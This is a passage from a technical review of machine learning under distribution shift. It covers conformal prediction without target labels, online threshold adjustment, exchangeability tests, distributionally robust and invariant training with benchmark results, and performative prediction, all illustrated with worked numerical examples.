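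Local exchangeability allows for sudden jumps if their dates are unpredictable, because a jump is then unlikely to fall between two nearby days. It fails when a jump has some definite probability of happening on a known date. For example, someone who thinks that a new records system next January might change the error rate can't treat days just before and after the switch as nearly exchangeable, however close they are.

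### Using target cases without outcomes

A hospital often has features from its own patients long before it has outcomes. Correia and Louizos use such unlabelled units to choose weights for the held-out source units. With a classifier, each unlabelled unit has a score for every possible class, so its true score must lie between the lowest and highest of these. These extremes bracket the unknown distribution of target scores. The algorithm picks the weights that minimise a bound on the loss of coverage, averaged over all values of α. The bound uses the area between the cumulative distributions of scores, a distance from optimal transport.

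The bracket built from the lowest and highest scores is valid under any shift but can be very wide. Correia and Louizos also tried a narrower one. It replaces the lowest score with the score of a class drawn from the model's probabilities, and the highest with the score of a class drawn at random. In their tests, this bracket usually contained the true distribution, but it isn't guaranteed to.

They used 300 labelled source images and 300 unlabelled target images, and aimed for 90% coverage. One collection came from wildlife cameras. The other, ImageNet-C, has photographs of 1,000 kinds of object with added noise, fog and other corruptions. The table gives average coverage and, in parentheses, the average number of classes in a prediction set. The optimal transport results are for the narrower bracket.

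| Images | No correction | Estimated importance weights | Optimal transport | Best achievable, with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 80% (24) | 80% (26) | 88% (46) | 90% (52) |
| Mild corruption | 79% (3) | 84% (5) | 95% (29) | 90% (11) |
| Moderate corruption | 59% (3) | 72% (13) | 94% (123) | 90% (80) |
| Severe corruption | 30% (3) | 48% (29) | 84% (266) | 90% (339) |

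Estimated importance weights recovered little of the lost coverage, even though the corruptions are covariate shifts. Optimal transport did much better but overshot the target coverage for mild and moderate corruption. With severe corruption, even the best threshold gives sets of 339 classes, which would be useless in practice, because the model no longer recognises the images and recalibration can't fix that. Correia and Louizos warn that their method can make coverage worse if there is little or no shift, so users should check for one first.

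Siahkali and colleagues study pseudo-calibration, which treats the model's own predictions for the target units as their true classes. They assume that the class shares stay the same and that the features within each class move only a limited distance. Coverage in the target population is then at least

1 − α − L − κρ

where L is the model's loss in the source population, which counts errors fully and narrow successes in part. ρ is the average distance that the features move, and κ is the fastest rate at which the model's margin between the true class and its closest rival can change. With an 80% target, a loss of 0.10 and a κρ of 0.15, the guarantee is 55%.

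In the basic method, the predicted class always has the lowest score, so the threshold is too low and each set contains either one class or none. Coverage therefore can't exceed the model's accuracy. Siahkali and colleagues raise the threshold by assigning random classes to the units about which the model is uncertain. They use labelled source data to decide how uncertain a unit must be to receive a random class.

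They tested both versions of pseudo-calibration with an 80% coverage target on three image collections, after changing the images' appearance and adding noise. On a collection with ten classes and moderate noise, the source threshold gave 52% coverage and basic pseudo-calibration gave 49%. The improved version gave 91%, with 3.8 classes per set, although 2.3 would have been enough for 80% coverage. On very noisy handwritten digits, it reached only 53%. Its coverage ranged from 53% to 93% across the nine main settings, so a user without target outcomes would not know whether the sets were too small or too large.

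### Adjusting the threshold after each outcome

If outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, the threshold can follow them. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference for this purpose in 2021. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, give its update rule as

qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + η(missₜ − α)

where missₜ is 1 if the true outcome was outside the set at time t and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.05, the threshold rises by 0.045 after a miss and falls by 0.005 after a success. One miss in ten keeps it level.

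Adding up the updates shows why the long-run error rate must be close to α. After T predictions, the threshold has moved by η × (number of misses − αT). Suppose all scores lie between 0 and 1, as they do if the score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. The threshold rises only when it is below a score and falls only when it is at or above one, so it can never get more than one step outside that range. If it starts inside the range, then

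|share of misses − α| ≤ (1 + η)/(ηT)

With a step size of η = 0.05, the share of misses is within 2.1 percentage points of 10% after 1,000 predictions, and within 0.21 points after 10,000. Smaller steps make the threshold steadier but weaken the bound. With η = 0.005, the bound is 20 points after 1,000 predictions.

The result assumes nothing about how the data arise, and it holds even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. But it guarantees only average coverage. If the threshold is 0.5 and a sudden change raises every score to 0.9, the method misses the outcomes of nine patients in a row before the threshold catches up. Covering too often later offsets these misses in the average but doesn't help those nine patients.

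The method also can't adjust to a prediction's outcome until that outcome is known. That may be practical for forecasts of tomorrow's electricity use, but for a model that predicts five-year survival, the adjustment would come five years late.

Liang and colleagues show that a method can have perfect long-run coverage and still be useless. To reach 90% coverage, for example, it can give a set containing every possible outcome 90% of the time and an empty set the other 10%. They propose measuring the gap between actual and intended coverage at each time, given the data so far, and call the sum of these gaps the regret. For the useless method, the gap is 0.1 when the set contains every outcome and 0.9 when it is empty, so the average gap stays at 0.18.

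Their own algorithm works in rounds, keeping one threshold throughout each round and then calculating a new one from that round's scores. While the data look stable, each round is three times as long as the one before. At each step, the algorithm checks whether the share of misses in any recent stretch of the round is too far from α. If it is, the algorithm ends the round and starts again with a short one. Liang and colleagues prove that, for independent data with N abrupt changes in T predictions, the regret grows no faster than √((N + 1)T), apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that no method of this kind can do better in the worst case. The average gap therefore shrinks as T grows if the number of changes stays fixed, but not if changes keep coming at a steady rate.

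The alarm level in the theorem is so high that, if coverage fell from 90% to zero at around the ten-thousandth prediction, the algorithm would need about 7,500 more predictions to detect the drop. A practical version would have to use a much lower level, which the theorem does not cover.

### Betting against exchangeability

A person who updates exchangeable beliefs can never conclude from the data that a lasting change has occurred, but she can test those beliefs separately. *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) does so with exchangeability martingales, which track the capital of someone betting against exchangeability. Each new unit gets a p-value, which is the rank of its score among all scores so far, divided by the number of units so far, with ties broken at random. If the units are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. No betting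 strategy at fair odds can then be expected to make money, and the capital has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value. She can therefore raise an alarm if it does, however long she has been watching.

For example, she could multiply her capital by 1.5 whenever the p-value is below one half and by 0.5 otherwise. If a change makes 80% of p-values fall below one half, her capital typically grows a hundredfold within about 25 units. But she loses steadily while nothing changes. If the change comes after 1,000 stable units, she would need about 800 more to recover her losses and reach a hundred times her starting capital. She therefore needs a strategy that risks very little until she starts to win.

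Vovk tested whether a well-known collection of 9,298 scanned handwritten digits was exchangeable in its original order. Each image's score compared its distance to the nearest image of another digit with its distance to the nearest image of the same digit. Betting on the ranks of these scores turned a capital of 1 into more than 10¹⁸, so the images were clearly not exchangeable.

He then tested two possible reasons separately. To test whether the digits' appearance had changed, he ranked each image only among images of the same digit. This detects a change in X given Y, which Vovk calls concept shift, although this report uses that term for a change in Y given X. The capital reached about 10¹⁰, and most of the growth came in the last 2,007 images, which had originally been a separate test set. A second test used only the labels, and its capital grew even larger than the general test's. So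 both the appearance of the digits and their mix or order had changed.

If the units are exchangeable, the product of the two capitals is also a fair bet, so the evidence can be combined. With the best combination of scores he tried, Vovk reached about 5 × 10⁴³. He chose the scores and the betting strategy partly because they worked on these data, which exaggerates the result. But even if it were divided by a million to allow for other attempts, the evidence against exchangeability would be overwhelming.

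All these tests need the true label of every image. A hospital that doesn't have outcomes yet can bet only on the features, so it will miss any change that doesn't affect them, such as the one in the earlier example with 2,000 coin tosses.

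## Training for the worst case and for stable relationships

A hospital without outcomes for its own patients can still ask for a model that someone trained with change in mind. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a way to do this without forecasting the shift. The trainer names a set 𝒬 of possible target distributions and looks for the model whose expected loss is smallest under the worst of them:

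min_θ max_{Q ∈ 𝒬} E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and ℓ for its loss. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) is the special case in which 𝒬 contains only the source distribution. Unlike the quantile method of Eastwood and colleagues, DRO does not need populations drawn at random. But someone has to choose 𝒬, and the guarantee covers only the distributions in it.

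### Choosing the set

Three kinds of set are common:

- A divergence ball contains every distribution within a stated divergence of the source. With the chi-square divergence, the condition is Σ (q − p)²/p ≤ ρ, where p and q are the probabilities of each kind of case in the source and in the other distribution.
- A Wasserstein ball contains every distribution that one can produce by moving the source cases a stated average distance, for example by raising every patient's blood pressure by three units.
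- A set of group mixtures contains every distribution that one can produce by changing the shares of known groups and leaving the cases within each group as they are.

Suppose a diagnostic model is wrong for 5% of patients under 80 and 30% of older patients, and patients under 80 make up 90% of the source population. Its average error in that population is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%. If the two groups were equal in size, the error would be 17.5%. The largest error for any mixture of the groups is 30%, when every patient is 80 or older.

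For a chi-square ball, the largest expected loss is

average loss + √(ρ × variance of the loss)

as long as this does not require negative probabilities. An error counts as 1 and a correct diagnosis as 0, so the variance here is 0.075 × 0.925 = 0.069. With a radius ρ of 0.1, the largest error is 0.075 + √0.0069, or about 15.8%.

If only the age groups' shares could change, a radius of 0.1 would let the older group grow from 10% to 19.5% of patients, and the error would be at most 9.9%. The figure of 15.8% is higher because the ball also contains distributions in which the model's mistakes become more common within each group. In the worst of these, mistakes are 2.1 times as common as before overall, and the error is 11% among younger patients and 50% among older ones.

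The guarantee of 15.8% does not apply to a target with equal shares of the two groups, where the error is 17.5%. That target is at a chi-square divergence of 1.78 from the source, far outside the ball. A ball large enough to include it gives a guarantee of only 43%, because it also includes many worse distributions that may never occur. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) say they avoid divergence balls for this reason, since they can lead to overly pessimistic models.

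Training for the worst case over group mixtures gives narrower protection. The guarantee of at most 30% error holds for any shares of the two groups, but it no longer applies if a new drug changes the symptoms of older patients and the model is then wrong for 45% of them.

### What protection costs

A larger set usually means a higher error if nothing changes. Suppose the hospital can choose between the model above (model A) and two others. Model B is wrong for 7% of younger patients and 17% of older patients, and model C is wrong for 11% of each group. The best choice depends on how large a share of older patients the hospital wants to prepare for.

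| Largest share of older patients in the set | Best model | Its largest error in the set | Its error in the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | A | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 20% | B | 9% | 8% |
| 50% | C | 11% | 11% |
| 100% | C | 11% | 11% |

A hospital that prepares for equal shares does 3.5 percentage points worse if its patient mix stays the same, but 6.5 points better than with model A if the shares become equal.

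A chi-square ball would lead to a different choice. When each prediction's error counts as 0 or 1, the largest error in the ball depends only on the average error and rises with it. Model A has the lowest average error, so it remains the best choice at any radius for which the formula holds. Worst-case training makes a difference with graded losses, which distinguish a near miss from a confident mistake, because the variance term then penalises models that make a few very large errors.

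Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, work out the same trade-off for Wasserstein balls. Suppose the source and target are a Wasserstein distance d apart, and the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance. For ordinary training, the bound on excess loss in the target includes a shift term of L × d. For DRO with radius r, the shift term is L times the distance that remains between the ball and the target, but the bound also includes a penalty that grows with r. If L is 2 percentage points and d is 5, the shift term is 10 points for ordinary training, 4 points for DRO with a radius of 3, and zero with a radius of 5. These are upper bounds, so a smaller bound for DRO does not prove that its actual loss is smaller.

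The source data don't determine d. Li and colleagues point out that most earlier guarantees let the radius shrink to zero as the sample grows, so DRO protects against overfitting rather than against a lasting shift. A simulation in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) is consistent with this interpretation. With a quadratic loss, robust training reduced the test loss by about 10% when the probability of a shift was zero, but by only about 5% when it was 25%.

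People who know something about the coming shift can use that knowledge to set the radius. According to Li and colleagues, DRO suits cases where the size of the shift is known but not its direction. When people know the direction but underestimate the size, a related method called robust satisficing can do better. For example, a company may expect demand to rise but not know by how much. In robust satisficing, the user chooses an acceptable loss instead of a radius, and the method minimises how quickly the loss can rise above that level as the target moves away from the source. Li and colleagues accept that reliable learning under arbitrary shifts is generally impossible when nothing is known about the shift, in line with the impossibility theorems for domain adaptation.

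### Groups known in advance

Sagawa and colleagues trained on group mixtures. The expected loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when the worst group has all the weight. The problem therefore becomes

min_θ max_g E_g[ℓ(θ; X, Y)]

where E_g is the average over group g. The trainer has to know each training case's group, but the model does not need to know the group of a new case. The method assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y within each group stays the same. In the language of exchangeability, a new unit has to be exchangeable with the source units of its own group, while the groups' shares may change in any way.

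Researchers choose the groups based on what they suspect the model might wrongly rely on. In Waterbirds, a collection of bird images, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, so a network can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues defined four groups, one for each combination of bird type and background. They also grouped CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, by hair colour and gender, and MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, by logical relation and the presence of negation words.

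At first, group-based training mostly failed. A large network can fit every training image, which brings its loss close to zero in every group. Such a network satisfies both ordinary and worst-case training, even though it may have memorised the 56 unusual birds without learning to recognise new ones. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit, either by penalising large parameters much more strongly or by stopping training early. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

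| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, ordinary training | 60.0 | 41.1 | 65.7 |
| Worst group, group-based training | 76.9 | 41.1 | 66.4 |
| Worst group, group-based training stopped early | 86.0 | 88.3 | 77.7 |
| Average, ordinary training | 97.3 | 94.8 | 82.5 |
| Average, group-based training stopped early | 93.2 | 91.8 | 81.4 |

Early stopping alone does not explain the gains, since with ordinary training it lowered worst-group accuracy to 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA. These gains were 12 to 47 points in the worst group, with a comparatively small loss of one to four points in average accuracy.

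Small groups remain a problem because a network's training loss understates its true loss more for them than for large groups. In one group-based model for Waterbirds, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues suggest adding C/√n_g to the training loss of a group with n_g cases, where C is a constant that the trainer must tune. The amount added for a group of 56 cases is then ten times the amount added for a group of 5,600.

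These results are strong evidence that the method works when someone has named the right groups. But the test groups were the same as the training groups, so the experiments did not test the method on a waterbird photographed against snow, or on a misleading cue that nobody had thought of.

### Looking for relationships that do not change

Invariance methods aim to find relationships that hold everywhere, without a list of groups to protect. They need data from several populations, which this literature calls environments, to identify which relationships change between them and which stay the same.

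Jonas Peters and colleagues proposed invariant causal prediction in 2016. They assume that the process by which an outcome arises from its direct causes is the same in every environment, while anything else may change. Their algorithm tests each subset of the features to see whether the outcome depends on it in the same way in all environments, and keeps the features common to every subset that passes. The algorithm works with named features such as age or blood pressure. A pixel has no fixed meaning across images, so a method for images has to construct its own features.

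Martin Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for this purpose in 2019. Their standard test, Coloured MNIST, uses artificially coloured images of handwritten digits. The shape of the digit agrees with the label in 75% of cases in every environment. The colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the target environment.

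Ordinary training produces a model that relies on colour, because colour is right 85% of the time on average, but its accuracy falls to 10% in the target. Worst-case training over mixtures of the two environments does the same, because colour is right at least 80% of the time in every mixture. Its guarantee does not cover the target, which is not a mixture of the two. But comparing the environments shows that the relationship between colour and label changes, from 90% to 80%, while that between shape and label stays the same.

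IRM turns that comparison into a training objective. It looks for features Φ(X) on which one and the same classifier β is the best possible in every environment. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the practical version as

min over Φ and β of (1/E) Σ_e [R_e(Φ, β) + λ‖∇_β R_e(Φ, β)‖²]

where E is the number of environments and R_e is the loss in environment e. The gradient ∇_β R_e measures how much a small change in the classifier would help in that environment. It is zero everywhere only if no environment would benefit from a classifier of its own. The constant λ determines how much weight this condition gets.

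In the colour example, the best pooled classifier based on colour gives its prediction a probability of 0.85, which is 0.05 too low for one environment and 0.05 too high for the other. If we code colour as +1 or −1 and use logistic loss, the squared gradient is 0.0025 in each environment. The average loss is 0.42 with colour and 0.56 with shape, so shape has the lower total of loss and penalty only if λ is above about 56. With λ = 10, a trainer who compared these two classifiers would still choose colour.

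The assumption behind IRM is that the expected outcome given Φ(X) is the same in every environment, including the target. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that this is close to covariate shift. IRM adds a search for the features that satisfy the assumption. For yes/no outcomes, the assumption is that units from different environments are exchangeable in Y given Φ(X), though not necessarily given all of X.

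### Why the search can fail

Two relationships that both change can combine into one that appears stable. Suppose two features have the same variance everywhere. In the first hospital, one feature averages +2 among ill patients and −2 among healthy ones, and the other averages +1 and −1. In the second hospital, the two features swap averages. Each feature's relationship with the disease changes, but their sum averages +3 among the ill and −3 among the healthy in both hospitals, so an invariance method would accept it. In a third hospital, where the two features average −1 and −2 among the ill and +1 and +2 among the healthy, the sum would average −3 among the ill and +3 among the healthy, and a model that relied on it would tend to classify ill patients as healthy and healthy patients as ill.

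Rosenfeld and colleagues prove how many environments are necessary to rule this out. In their model, some features have the same distribution given the outcome in every environment, and d others, the changing features, do not. If the observations are a linear function of all these features, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d environments. With d or fewer, the predictor that minimises the IRM objective uses the changing features, as in the example, where two hospitals were not enough for two features. Sometimes a predictor that uses only changing features has a lower training loss than the correct one. An image can have hundreds of changing features, but few data sets come from that many hospitals.

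The result for non-linear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the ideal one close to the training data and uses the changing features everywhere else. With 1,000 such features, the two can differ on fewer than one in ten trillion training cases, so the constructed predictor's penalty is practically zero. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it makes the same predictions as an ordinarily trained model on almost every case. If the changing relationships reverse there, its error rate can be about 97.5% or higher. More training environments help only if they cover the possible target environments, in which case ordinary training would also work.

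This theorem proves that such a predictor exists and that the IRM objective does almost nothing to rule it out. It does not prove that training a real network would produce that predictor, which would have to be tested by experiment.

### The first large comparisons

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, which tests training methods on seven collections of images from several domains, such as photographs and sketches. They compared nine algorithms, using three rules for choosing settings. When carefully implemented, ordinary training did as well as the best of the other algorithms. Eastwood and colleagues (2022) report average accuracies for five of the collections that show the same pattern.

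| Collection | Ordinary training | IRM | Group-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| PACS | 85.5 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.6 | 43.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 33.9 | 33.3 |
| Average | 63.3 | 61.6 | 60.9 |

DomainNet accounts for most of the difference. Without it, the averages are 68.9, 68.5 and 67.6, so IRM does about as well as ordinary training, but no better.

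DomainBed's domains differ mainly in style. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled shifts that arise in practice, such as the change from one wildlife camera to another. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) reports that ordinary training was hard to beat on WILDS too, and calls its strong performance a persistent puzzle.

One possible explanation is that the methods prepare for changes that rarely happen. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined this in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, using WhyShift, a collection of tabular data on income, health insurance, residential mobility, traffic accidents and taxi journeys. They tried 22 methods in more than 86,000 configurations. They then compared source and target over the range of features common to both, and divided the loss in accuracy into a part due to changes in the distribution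 of the features (X) and a part due to changes in the distribution of the outcome given those features (Y given X).

Liu and colleagues found 169 pairs of source and target where accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87% of them (80% according to the paper's introduction), a change in Y given X caused more than half of the loss. Concept shift was therefore the usual reason for a large drop, but the figure does not measure how often the relationship changes when accuracy holds up. The researchers suspect missing features are responsible, and they expect the problem to be rarer with images and text, where the input usually contains most of what someone needs to determine the label.

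| Shift | Fall in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y given X |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Taxi journeys, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, younger to older Californians (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

The ranking of methods changed from one shift to the next, and DRO's results depended heavily on its settings. For the move from California to Puerto Rico, adding a feature for how well people speak English worked better. It raised accuracy in Puerto Rico from 71.4% to 79.7% and cut the drop in accuracy between the two places from 10.3 points to 2.1. This worked without a worst-case set because most of the apparent change in Y given X came from a language difference that the original features omitted. Finding that feature required some idea of how the two places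 differ.

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* covers 15 other prediction tasks. Robust methods sometimes reduced the gap between source and target accuracy, but they also lowered source accuracy. The gap can shrink without any improvement in target accuracy. For example, a model with 78% accuracy in the source and 75% in the target has a smaller gap than one with 85% and 75%, but is no more accurate in either population. In TableShift, target accuracy also tended to rise roughly linearly with source accuracy across models. In WhyShift, however, this relationship was strong for the artificial change in age but weak when Y given X had changed, so choosing the model with the highest source accuracy is less reliable in that case.

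### Comparisons since 2025

More recent comparisons have not overturned these findings. In August 2025, Liu and colleagues expanded WhyShift to 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Robust methods were still no better than ordinary ones, and model type and tuning mattered more than the shape or radius of the set. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites another 2025 result, in which a more thoroughly tuned version of ordinary training outperformed all recent methods on DomainBed.

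In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They compared ordinary training with eight specialised methods, using the same data splits and search for settings. For reference, they also trained a network directly on target data.

| Task | Ordinary training | Best specialised method | Trained on target data |
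|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults (vibration and sound) | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment (video, sound and text) | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal, which is fair for sentiment but less so for motor faults, where the best method gained more than eight points. But the method that did best on the kitchen videos came last on motor faults, slightly behind ordinary training, so a user could not have picked the right method for one task from results on another. Most of these methods try to balance or align the different kinds of input, and none is a pure test of DRO or IRM.

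Large pretrained models have reduced some of these problems because they are trained on more kinds of data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested how much of their success depends on this. It divided a web-scale image collection into natural photographs and drawings or other renditions, then trained CLIP, a model that links images with text, on only one of the two. CLIP then generalised to other domains only about as well as models trained on ImageNet, a much smaller collection of photographs. Its usual robustness therefore seems to come mostly from having the other domain in its training data. Users still benefit from this robustness, but it does not extend to domains that are absent from the web.

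*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compares vision-language models' general accuracy with their accuracy on the group where they do worst. One test uses hair colour in CelebA, with gender as the misleading cue. The other uses images of cars with two misleading cues, the background and an accompanying object such as a cow or a traffic light. The paper concludes that larger models alone do not solve the problem.

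Pretrained models now exist for tabular data too. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine of them on credit, voting and childhood lead exposure. All nine did worse under shift, regardless of how they were pretrained, with gaps between 0.003 and 0.060. These gaps are modest, but three data sets are a small sample of possible shifts. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) proposes another use of pretraining, which automates the remedy that worked for Puerto Rico. The method uses a language model to encode the meaning of each feature and can add background information about the target, in the hope of supplying what the source data lack.

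Worst-case training has also had clear successes. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) combines it with a small amount of unlabelled target data. This raised target accuracy over ordinary training by 38.9 points on Waterbirds, 49.5 on CelebA and 6.6 on Coloured MNIST. Most of the competing methods did little better than ordinary training, and some did worse. The method is designed for data with a strong misleading cue, which all three tests have.

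### Tuning and the choice of test shifts

Defenders of these methods reply that the standard tests use the wrong shifts. An invariance method discards a cue that is useful in the source, so it can perform better only where the cue stops working. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) separates these cases for a text classifier trained on data in which an actor cue correlated with the label.

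| Accuracy on test texts where the cue is | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 75.9% | 71.6% |
| In agreement with the label | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| In conflict with the label | 57.4% | 67.1% |

IRM's accuracy is much steadier than that of ordinary training, but it is higher only in the last row. Among texts that contain the cue, IRM has the higher overall accuracy only if the cue conflicts with the label in more than about 60% of them. A benchmark that mixes the conditions evenly would favour ordinary training and hide that IRM had worked as intended.

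*Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) makes a related point about Coloured MNIST, which usually has two domains where colour agrees with the label and one where it is reversed. Adding a third domain where colour agrees leaves a large gap between typical and worst accuracy, but adding a second reversed domain nearly closes it, because the training data then always include a reversed domain. The same algorithms can therefore look fragile or robust depending on which domains the tester includes.

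But IRM still fails in some tests with a reversed cue. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports accuracies in the reversed domain of 21.1% for ordinary training, 21.5% for IRM and 21.2% for group-based training. Its own method reached 59.9%, so higher accuracy was possible. On a different version of Coloured MNIST, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) found a small advantage for IRM that shrank with more data. IRM's accuracy was 72% with 500 training cases and 91% with 2,000, compared with 69% and 90% for ordinary training. The paper suggests that group-based and similar methods suit simple cues that change strongly, such as colour or background, and are less suited to the subtler changes in DomainBed.

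The other dispute is about tuning. In the example with colour and shape, IRM needs a λ above 56, but no one tuning on held-out source data would choose one that large, because colour is right 85% of the time there and shape only 75%. Defenders can fairly say that selecting settings on source data puts their methods at a disadvantage. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz answer that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. The hospital in the example has to choose λ without any target labels.

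Some favourable results depend on information such a hospital would not have. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports better accuracy than ordinary training on every real dataset it used from DomainBed, but it chose its settings using validation data from the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) discusses the risk of such leaks and adds that pretrained weights, which most comparisons use, may already contain information about the test domain. These leaks can also benefit ordinary training.

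A few labelled target cases would be enough to choose λ. In 20 cases from the reversed domain, the colour rule would be right about twice and the shape rule about 15 times. But a trainer with those labels would also see that each colour now predicts the opposite label. She could reverse the colour rule and get 90% accuracy, compared with 75% for shape, the stable relationship that IRM was designed to find.

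## When the new cases respond to the model

A trainer who adjusts her model to 20 labelled target cases assumes that the target population will stay the same once the model is in use. This assumption is reasonable for images of digits but less reasonable for borrowers. If a bank predicts that a borrower has a high risk of default, it charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The bank trained its model on records of people who paid other rates.

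Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they are meant to predict. They write D(θ) for the joint distribution of X and Y that results from deploying the model with parameters θ. They assume that deploying the same model again produces the same distribution, which rules out changes with other causes. Under this assumption, cases are partially exchangeable, with one group for each model that someone could deploy. A model that nobody has deployed is a group without data, like a future date.

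### Retraining until the data stop moving

Suppose a population's average outcome is 10 plus half the published prediction. If the model predicts 0, the average is 10. Retraining on those data gives a prediction of 10, which raises the average to 15. The next predictions are 15, 17.5 and 18.75. They approach 20, where the prediction equals the average it produces, since 10 + 20/2 = 20.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of influence makes economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, three economists replied in 1954 that if the outcome lies between 0 and 1 and depends continuously on the prediction, at least one prediction comes true. The outcome cannot be below a prediction of 0 or above a prediction of 1, so the two must be equal at some point as the prediction moves from 0 to 1.

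Perdomo and colleagues extend this idea to trained models. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the distribution that it produces itself:

θ_PS minimises E_{D(θ_PS)}[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] over θ

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the population reacts. Changing the parameters by one unit moves the distribution by at most ε in Wasserstein distance. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the parameters and the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. With squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε must be below 1 for this bound to guarantee convergence. In the example, ε is 0.5, and each retraining halves the distance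 to the stable point of 20.

Retraining can fail when the reaction is stronger. If the average outcome is 10 plus 1.5 times the prediction, the predictions starting from 0 are 0, 10, 25, 47.5 and keep growing. If it is 10 minus the prediction, they alternate between 0 and 10 and never reach the stable point of 5. There may be no stable point, for example if the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise.

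### Stable and optimal models

A stable model need not be the best one. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss after the population has reacted:

θ_PO minimises E_{D(θ)}[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] over θ

Now θ also determines the distribution. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, and we can adapt their example to a platform with two kinds of video. If predictions had no influence, 70% of visitors would finish a video of the popular kind and 30% would finish one of the other kind. But the platform displays videos more prominently if it predicts that people will finish them, so each percentage point by which a prediction exceeds 50% adds 0.2 points to the true share, and each point below 50% subtracts 0.2. The table gives the figures for popular videos, and those for the other kind mirror them.

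| Prediction | Share who finish | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (ignores the reaction) | 74% | 0.194 |
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83% (optimal) | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's prediction is more than six points too high, but it pushes visitors towards behaviour that is easier to predict, which lowers the total error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and connect it with the power of digital platforms. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never count against it. A platform at 75%, for example, would find its predictions confirmed every month and could not tell from those data that another model has a lower loss. Perdomo and colleagues prove, however, that stable and optimal models are close together if the reaction is weak and the loss is well behaved.

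### Measuring the reaction

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies populations in which the average outcome is a fixed signal plus β times the prediction. (This β is not the one in the convergence condition.) Two rounds of retraining are enough to find β. In the first example, where the signal is 10, the predictions went from 0 to 10 and then to 15. The second step was half as long as the first, so β is 0.5. Dividing the signal by 1 − 0.5 gives the stable point of 20 without further retraining.

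Hardt notes that this shortcut fails if anything else changes in the meantime. Suppose the signal rises from 10 to 12 before the second round. The predictions are then 0, 10 and 17. This gives an estimate of 0.7 for β and a stable point of 33 instead of the correct 24.

Hardt also proves that retraining can settle under strong positive feedback if the trainer penalises large predictions. With a signal of 10, a β of 1.5 and a penalty weight of 1, the predictions tend to 20, but the actual average at that point is 40. If every prediction is off by the same factor, the videos are still ranked in the right order, but the error is serious in a forecast of how long people will watch. If the feedback differs between videos, the order can be wrong too.

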